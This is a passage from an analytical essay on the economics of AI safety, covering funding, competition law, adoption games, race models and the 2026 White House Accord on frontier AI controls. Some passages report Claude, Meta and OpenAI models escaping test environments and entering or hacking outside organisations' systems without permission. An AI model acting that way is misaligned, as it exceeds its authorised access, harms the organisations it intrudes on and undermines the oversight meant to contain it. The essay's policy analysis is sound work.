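Requiring laboratories to share their discoveries could make the shortage worse. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less if others expect them to give away advances they paid for. They also worry that calling safety a global public good could weaken the leading developers' responsibility, as one would expect from the volunteer's dilemma.

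Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes. If the developers had to own an insurer together, they would all fund its safety research, which would solve the problem of who pays. But Trout accepts that an insurer would not fund speculative new designs unrelated to its customers' products. Those designs would still need public grants.

### What competition law allows

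Laboratories could also agree on who should look for what and how to share the cost. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines whether American competition law allows such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. If an agreement fixes prices, divides markets or restricts output, courts usually condemn it without looking at its effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

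Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety research, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports. An agreement to pause development would be much riskier, because a court could treat it as a restriction of output. But even lawful cooperation may not happen if laboratories fear an expensive investigation. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what the law permits. In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000.

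Those guidelines would have given the leading laboratories little protection anyway. They treated a research collaboration as safe from challenge if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. In a field of five laboratories, no collaboration of more than two could have met this test.

A 1993 law on cooperative research offers more protection. It applies the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that notifies the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The law protects only those making or carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify. Felstead suggests widening it to cover safety pauses. He also supports a new exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats.

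Competition law does little to prevent the simplest kind of best-shot provision, in which one laboratory finds a method by itself and publishes it. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it shouldn't restrict this. It matters more when several laboratories want to share a cost that none would bear alone, or to divide the search so that they don't all try the same idea.

Some cooperation has happened under existing law. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead considers this a useful start but notes that tests on unreleased models could catch problems earlier.

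### If partial results add up

The sycophancy remedy combined ideas from several teams, and developers have improved reinforcement learning from human feedback in many small steps. Both examples support a rival view that safety knowledge accumulates from many partial results, which makes it closer to a sum than to a best shot.

In a small test by Chen and colleagues, agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3 per cent of the safety gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1 per cent when they could not. In another comparison, removing the survey of earlier literature reduced the share closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. If only the best of five independent attempts mattered, hiding the other agents' results would make no difference. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the view that discoveries build on each other.

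The two views lead to different predictions about funding. Suppose two funders, with incomes of 14 and 10, behave like the neighbours in the earlier examples.

| | Efforts add up | Only the largest effort counts |
|---|---|---|
| What the two funders give | 6 and 2 | 7 and 0, or 0 and 5 |
| Level of the good | 8 | 7 or 5 |
| Level if an outsider funds a separate project of 2 | 8.67 | 7 or 5 |

If efforts add up, both funders give, and a small outside grant helps a little, although the funders cut their own gifts by two-thirds of the grant. If only the largest effort counts, one funder pays for everything and the small project is wasted. An outsider would do better to give the 2 to the leading funder, who would then raise its effort from 7 to 8. Blomquist and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating resources on key technical problems where a best-shot rule applies.

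When one funder is much richer than the other, both rules can lead to the same contributions. With incomes of 20 and 4, the richer funder gives 10 and the poorer one gives nothing under either rule. Finding that one rich company pays for most research would therefore not show that safety is a best-shot good.

Uncertainty also brings the two views closer together. When independent attempts can fail, each one adds to the chance of success, so they combine much like a sum even if one success is enough. The sum seems to describe work on known failures better, since each result improves on the last. The best-shot model is a better fit for attempts at a new kind of AI design, although funding several different designs still makes sense there.

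### Who pays now

The clearest recent funding figures come from the Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In February 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

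The UK AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* lists sixteen funders, including public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

Researchers submitted more than 800 applications, and the institute chose 60 projects from a shortlist of 101. Funding the other 41 at the same average grant would have cost about £18 million more, though some may not have deserved funding. Many researchers outside the laboratories are therefore willing to do the work if someone else funds it. The institute planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but later said on its website that a similar programme that year was unlikely. It still expects to offer other academic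 grants.

Companies also support outside research. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Each grant is worth up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also has a fund for independent safety research.

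The laboratories' internal spending on safety is much harder to estimate, partly because, as Trout observes, safety work overlaps with improving products. He reports an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in one year. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is roughly 0.15 per cent of that. This comparison leaves out OpenAI's own safety teams, but it shows how small the outside fund is relative to the industry.

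In Varian's model, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides the good. The leading laboratories are plausible candidates. They have the AI models, computing power and specialists, so their costs are low, and a disaster could ruin them. Governments represent many more people who would suffer from a disaster, but they usually have to hire experts. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states could form a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a good to provide it whatever others do.

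With sixteen contributors, the fund seems closer to Arce and Sandler's case, in which one actor may produce a good while many finance it, than to a strict best-shot game. Its 60 projects cover fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, which makes sense if each attempt may fail and the group wants them to be independent.

The fund's growth is harder to explain under either rule. Under both, a contribution from one funder gives the others a reason to contribute less. Yet six more funders joined after the first group had put in £15 million. They may have wanted to match what others gave, as people did in the experiments where contributions added up, or they may have concluded from the large number of applications that the money would be useful.

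Other motives could explain much of the spending without any public-goods model. Felstead notes that companies may have a commercial reason to make AI safe if they fear costly regulation or their customers demand safety. Credits introduce researchers to the donor's own service, and Thinking Machines has open-weight models that the research could make safer. Some funders may simply want to help, like the keen volunteers in Bergstrom and colleagues' experiments. A better test would be whether laboratories cut their own research on rare catastrophes when governments pay for more of it. Free riding would lead them to do so, but reputation and a wish to help would not necessarily have that effect.

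### When agents make research cheap

Experienced people seem to be the scarce input inside the laboratories. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say they have far too few researchers to pursue all their promising directions. They had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost by relying on the weaker supervisor, in 800 hours of work costing about $18,000 ($22 an hour), including training.

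Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 experienced safety researchers. They paid each researcher $150 an hour for up to eight hours to develop an idea, so an idea could cost $1,200. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people made proposals. This took them 6.4 hours on average, which would cost about $130 in model use if all five agents ran throughout.

The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between the two. But starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, so on these problems the agents needed little guidance about what to try.

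A lower price has a large effect in the volunteer's dilemma. The next table uses the earlier example of five laboratories that each value a method at 10 and cannot agree on who should pay for it.

| | Discovery costs 4 | Discovery costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory pays with chance | 20% | 55% |
| Nobody pays | 32% | 2% |
| More than one pays | 27% | 87% |
| Average total spending | 4.1 | 1.1 |

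At the lower price, laboratories duplicate each other's work most of the time, but this hardly matters because the work is so cheap. The gain is similar when research can fail. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the laboratories now make four attempts instead of one, and the chance of a discovery rises from 50 to 94 per cent. Six attempts would be best for the group, but would raise the chance only to 98 per cent.

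However, agents that all run on the same model may not make independent attempts. The agents nearly all chose the same technique for sycophancy, and if it had failed, more agents would have added little. Chen and colleagues made the agents more original by accepting only methods that another model judged novel enough. In open-ended tests, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

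The low price also depends on having good tests. The agents could improve only what a benchmark measured, and improvements made using a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. Each failure needed three to five benchmarks, many of which other research teams had already built. Agents have nothing to optimise for a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, which would make every attempt slow and expensive. Cheap agents therefore shift the main cost of discovery from finding remedies to finding and measuring failures.

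This could change which part of the research is the public good. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Only Anthropic could run this search, because nobody else had the early version, but other laboratories could run similar searches on their own unreleased models. They would then have less need to copy each other's remedies or check claims about them, and more need for shared benchmarks and search tools.

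## Frontier AI at the adoption stage

A laboratory that publishes a safety method makes only its own models safer until other developers adopt the method. In the joint game, one refusal makes such a method worthless. That assumption is too strict for many of the dangers from frontier AI but close to the truth for a few.

### What one refusal does to the total risk

Suppose that each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that a safety method reduces this to 0.1 per cent for any developer that adopts it. The figures are hypothetical. If the five risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is

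1 − 0.9^(number who refuse) × 0.999^(number who adopt)

The last column of the table shows what the total would be if only the most dangerous developer counted, as under a strict weakest-link rule.

| Developers that adopt | Total risk | Points removed by the latest adopter | Total risk under a strict weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | – | 10% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 6.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 7.2 | 10% |
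| 3 | 19.2% | 8.0 | 10% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 8.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 9.9 | 0.1% |

The first four adoptions remove about three-quarters of the risk that the method can remove, so partial adoption is well worth having. Under the strict rule, it would achieve nothing. Once four developers have adopted the method, the last developer accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Its adoption would cut the remaining total to about a twentieth of what it was, whereas the first adoption cuts the initial total by only a sixth.

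The result depends heavily on whether the developers' failures are independent. If the developers that refuse all have the same flaw in their models, and the same circumstances would trigger it in each, the total risk is about 10 per cent whether one developer refuses or five do. It falls only when the last one adopts, so the strict weakest-link rule is nearly right. The rule is also nearly right if an attacker can choose whose model to misuse.

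The risk also depends on how capable the laggard's models are. If they were so weak that the laggard had only a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without the method, its refusal would leave a total risk of 1.4 per cent instead of 10.4. Refusal by a small developer is therefore a much less urgent problem than refusal by a leading one.

The developers' incentives also differ from those in the joint game. Suppose each developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Adopting reduces a developer's expected loss by 6.5 if no other developer adopts and by 9.9 if all the others do.

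| Cost of adopting | What self-interested developers do |
|---|---|
| Below 6.5 | Adopt, whatever the others do |
| 6.5 to 9.9 | Adopt only if enough others do |
| 9.9 to 40.5 | Refuse, although all five would gain if all adopted |
| Above 40.5 | Refuse, and universal adoption would not be worth its cost to them |

Doubt that the others will adopt can prevent adoption only in the second row. Under a strict weakest-link rule, such doubt could prevent adoption at any cost up to 9.9. When the risks are independent, free riding is the larger problem, because it occurs at every cost from 9.9 to 40.5. Promises would not help at those costs, since each developer would refuse to adopt even if it fully trusted the others.

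### Harm to strangers and harm to customers

This calculation applies to harm that reaches people who never dealt with the developer, such as a loss of control over an AI system or a model's help in making a biological weapon. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four milder incidents, in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which their models also reached beyond the test environment. Organisations whose systems are entered in this way cannot protect themselves by buying from a more careful developer.

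Other harms fall mainly on the laggard's own customers. If one developer's chatbot gives false advice about cancelling a booking, people who use another developer's chatbot are no worse off. Customers can also switch, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault, and not every developer needs to adopt the same remedy.

The market may still supply too little safety in these cases. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The model covers errors that more training can reduce, not catastrophes. It has four steps:

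- The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
- Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
- Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
- The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

The firms bear the losses from accidents. The provider's investment makes the model safer for all of them, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. In both cases, each additional piece of training data prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

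Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little, because its fees give it only part of the benefits it creates. Suppose an investment of 6 would save three agencies 3 each, or 9 in total. If the provider can collect half of the savings in fees, it would receive only 4.5, so it does not invest. This is a hold-up problem, since the provider must spend the money before it bargains.

The agencies, by contrast, tend to spend more on their own safety training than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow the use of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

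A requirement can also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this for a provider and a specialist firm that adapts the provider's model. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, so the final level is 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

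Now suppose a rule makes the specialist responsible for a final level of at least 1.6. The provider can then get 3.2 by leaving all the work to the specialist, and the final level falls from 2 to 1.6. If the rule instead required at least 1.1 from the provider and a final level of 2.2, each company would get 3.19. Both would be better off than without a rule, because each could count on the other's effort.

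Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the effect to the simpler costs and the lack of competition between specialist firms in the model by Laufer and colleagues. So the effect is possible but may not be common. Both models suggest that providers can easily do too little safety work, even when the people harmed are paying customers further down the chain.

### What a developer gives up

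Besides taking time and computing power, a safety method can make a model less useful. For example, the Chinese AI company Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

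The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. The lower score means the model is less useful to criminals, but also to companies that want to test their own defences. A model that scores 81 per cent can still do most of what the test measures, so Moonshot gave up little capability for a limited gain in safety. Moonshot also published the model's weights, so others could try to train the missing skills back in. The hacking score doesn't show whether the model became worse at other work, such as ordinary programming.

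Competition can also raise the cost of adopting a method so much that no developer adopts it, even when all would be better off if everyone did. Suppose a method costs each of the five developers 2 to run. A developer that uses it also loses business worth 10 to rivals that don't, and one that refuses while the others adopt wins business worth 10 from them. Adopting then always costs a developer 12 more than refusing, which exceeds the 9.9 it could gain, so nobody adopts. If all five adopted, customers would have no reason to move, and each developer would pay 2 and avoid an expected loss of 40.5.

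However, the leading developers also have a lot to lose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports on a leaked share prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of catastrophic or existential risks. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $2 trillion, cutting the company's own chance of causing one from 10 to 0.1 per cent would be worth about $200 billion to its owners, but a further cut to 0.001 per cent would be worth only about $2 billion.

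Whether a developer adopts an expensive method may therefore depend mostly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Two equally selfish developers could choose differently because they disagree about the risk. Even the larger figure leaves out all losses to people outside the company.

### Slowing down is a different decision

A developer can also reduce risk by slowing down, which gives safety research more time to catch up. Slowing down is separate from adopting safety methods, because a developer can adopt every known method and still race, or slow down without changing how it trains its models.

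In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace frontier AI development, and several other leaders of American AI companies supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate

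e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

A simple case shows how the results arise. Suppose the risk jumps to a constant rate λ a year as soon as the leading firm passes the threshold. Two firms that are level with the threshold can keep pace with it at speed g, or they can race. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year, but they face the risk λ. Pacing is therefore better for both if

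λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Now suppose one firm is ahead, at the threshold, and its rival is racing to catch up. Until the rival arrives, the leader alone decides whether there is any risk. By racing, it would make its own profits grow faster by (1 − g)α a year, so it prefers to pace only if

λ > (1 − g)α

With α at 0.2, β at 0.1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 5 and 10 per cent a year.

| Risk of disaster per year above the threshold | Possible equilibria |
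|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the same three regions exist when the risk also rises with the distance above the threshold. In the middle region, the firms can end up racing even though both would rather pace. For example, if the risk is 7 per cent a year and the firms discount the future at 15 per cent, a firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit if both pace and 8.3 times if both race. But once one firm races past the threshold, the other would lose profits by pausing without removing the risk.

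Restraint in this model is a strict weakest-link good because the less restrained firm determines the risk for both. In the five-developer example, by contrast, each adopter removed some risk whatever the others did. Doubt about what rivals will do is therefore a more serious obstacle to slowing down than to adopting a method.

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster, the risk is higher or the firms are more patient. The threat of a future race can also lead firms to hold back now. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Publishing internal test results could therefore help the industry slow down even if it didn't make any model safer.

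*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race among three laboratories instead of two firms. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and finishing earlier gives it a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Every laboratory adds to the danger, not just the leader, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three hope to gain.

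In Gan's main scenario, the three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the research share at the level best for all three together would lengthen the time to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

Laboratories race in this model because each wants the prize and ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the others. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between the two probabilities if it happens before laboratories take the harm to everyone into account, and less if it happens afterwards. Averaged over both orders, it closes 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in a milder scenario where racing has a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

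These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose to race at that speed. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether the real contest is that strong. If the race took less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would lead the laboratories in the model to choose that speed.

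Gan also compares slowing down with spending more on safety. If every laboratory had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of the usual 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Gan assumes that half of the normal progress in safety needs time but no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power. Five times as much computing power therefore speeds up safety research by only 62 per cent, while the common rule gives researchers nearly four times as long.

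A method that cut each developer's risk a hundredfold, as in the five-developer example, would be far more effective than the extra spending Gan considers. Gan's comparison is therefore a reason to slow down while good methods are lacking, but it is not evidence that adopting a good method would achieve little.

In Gan's model, one laboratory can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. The model attributes a third of the danger to each laboratory. If one slowed to the pace of the common rule and the other two carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent. In the model the others also slow down, but only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that pauses while its rival races past the threshold removes no risk. Which model fits better depends on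 whether the danger comes mainly from the single most capable system or from every laboratory that builds advanced ones.

Gan finds one way to slow the race without a rule on speed. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace the common rule would set. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave out some research, and that foreign rivals can also use the published findings. The result also depends on laboratories giving up the lead that makes them want to race, which they are unlikely to do voluntarily.

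### Paying developers to be careful

A government could try to change these incentives with money. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study competitors that divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. They compute the Nash equilibria numerically, then change the price of computing power or subsidize one competitor.

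They find that, among identical competitors, more expensive computing power improves safety only if performance grows faster than safety as developers use more of it. Suppose a higher price leads a developer to halve its computing power, which reduces its performance by 43 per cent and its safety work by 24 per cent. Safety work then increases relative to performance. If the two percentages were reversed, safety would fall further behind. A tax on AI chips could therefore help or harm, depending on whether performance or safety grows faster with computing power, which nobody has measured well.

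The effect of a subsidy depends on who gets it. A large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make disaster as unlikely as one likes. A given amount often does more good if it goes to the more productive competitor. Subsidising a competitor that is much more worried about safety than its rivals also typically helps, but subsidising one that is only slightly more worried often makes everyone less safe. This could happen because a competitor can spend an unrestricted subsidy on performance as well as safety, and its rivals may cut their own safety spending to keep up.

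Paying developers to adopt a specific method avoids part of this problem, because a developer receives nothing until it uses the method. In the example where adopting costs a developer 12, the last laggard would gain 9.9 from its own adoption, so it needs a payment of slightly more than 2.1. A developer that expects nobody else to adopt needs slightly more than 5.5. If the last laggard adopted, each of the other four would also gain 9.9, which is more than the whole payment. But the payment requires a test that shows whether a developer uses the method, and a way to keep it from stopping once it has the money.

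### The White House Accord

The leading American developers have tried a promise instead of payments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

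- Internal controls, which monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work.
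- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but the companies will carry them out in any case. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions Trump's plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

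Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mascellino points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. No Chinese developer signed it, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and neither did Microsoft, which also builds AI models.

### How far the promise can go

Some developers might be willing to adopt costly controls but fear that their rivals won't. A joint pledge can help them, especially if everyone knows what it requires. In Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, pledges helped weakest-link groups far more when everyone knew how much effort was enough.

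The Accord calls for "robust" controls but sets no maximum level of risk for a model and no test that it must pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This weakens the promise, because two companies could both keep it with very different controls, and neither would know how much the other was doing. The companies could solve this problem by using the regular meetings to agree on measurable standards.

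The audits could also reduce doubt, but only if rivals learn the results. Under the four layers, auditors report to the company's own board, and the company is not required to show the findings to the public or the other signers. A short public statement of what each auditor tested and found would reassure competitors more than another internal check.

A promise does much less to make a developer adopt when it would lose by adopting even if all its rivals did. In the five-developer example, the Accord might be enough when adopting costs up to 9.9. When competition raises the cost to 12, a developer has reason to sign the Accord and then do as little as it can. The Accord offers no money to make up the difference, so the developer would comply only if breaking its promise did more than 2.1 worth of damage to its reputation. A public signature beside the president's may put that much at stake,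 at least if outsiders can tell that the company has broken its word.

The promise also cannot bind developers that did not sign it. If four developers out of five cut their risk a hundredfold and an equally capable fifth does not, the total risk is still 10.4 per cent. Gaps in the Accord's coverage matter less if the developers outside it are further from the frontier. But signers may also be less willing to accept costly controls, since they could lose customers to developers that did not sign.

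The Accord also does not commit a company to using methods that other laboratories discover. A developer could put all four layers in place and still ignore a free remedy for a known fault, as long as its own controls did not require it. The Accord is therefore better seen as a way to check what developers do than as an agreement to adopt a method. Such checks would be valuable if the companies later agreed on methods, because without checks it is hard to trust a company's promise to use one.

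Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. The Accord's audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. Slowing the race may not have been one of the Accord's aims, so Gan's conclusion is a reason to doubt that the Accord is sufficient, but it does not show that the Accord has failed to meet its aims.

Defenders of self-regulation see it as an achievement. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that safety does not conflict with innovation because it is how companies earn trust. Zuckerberg made a similar case, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. If they are right that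 customers reward careful companies, adopting safety measures costs less than the competitive example assumes, and a voluntary promise may be enough.

The defenders can also point out that five leading rivals made the same promise on the same day, so none of them had to go first. Three of the signers had already disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments, which is the danger the controls address. The board committee could also matter, because its independent directors would give internal safety warnings a route around executives. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

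The argument from trust is weaker for rare catastrophes because, as Trout pointed out, customers can't easily tell which company has made a catastrophe less likely. For such dangers, the promise depends on auditors willing to report a failure and boards willing to delay a profitable model because of it. Amodei, who had called for slower development, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start".
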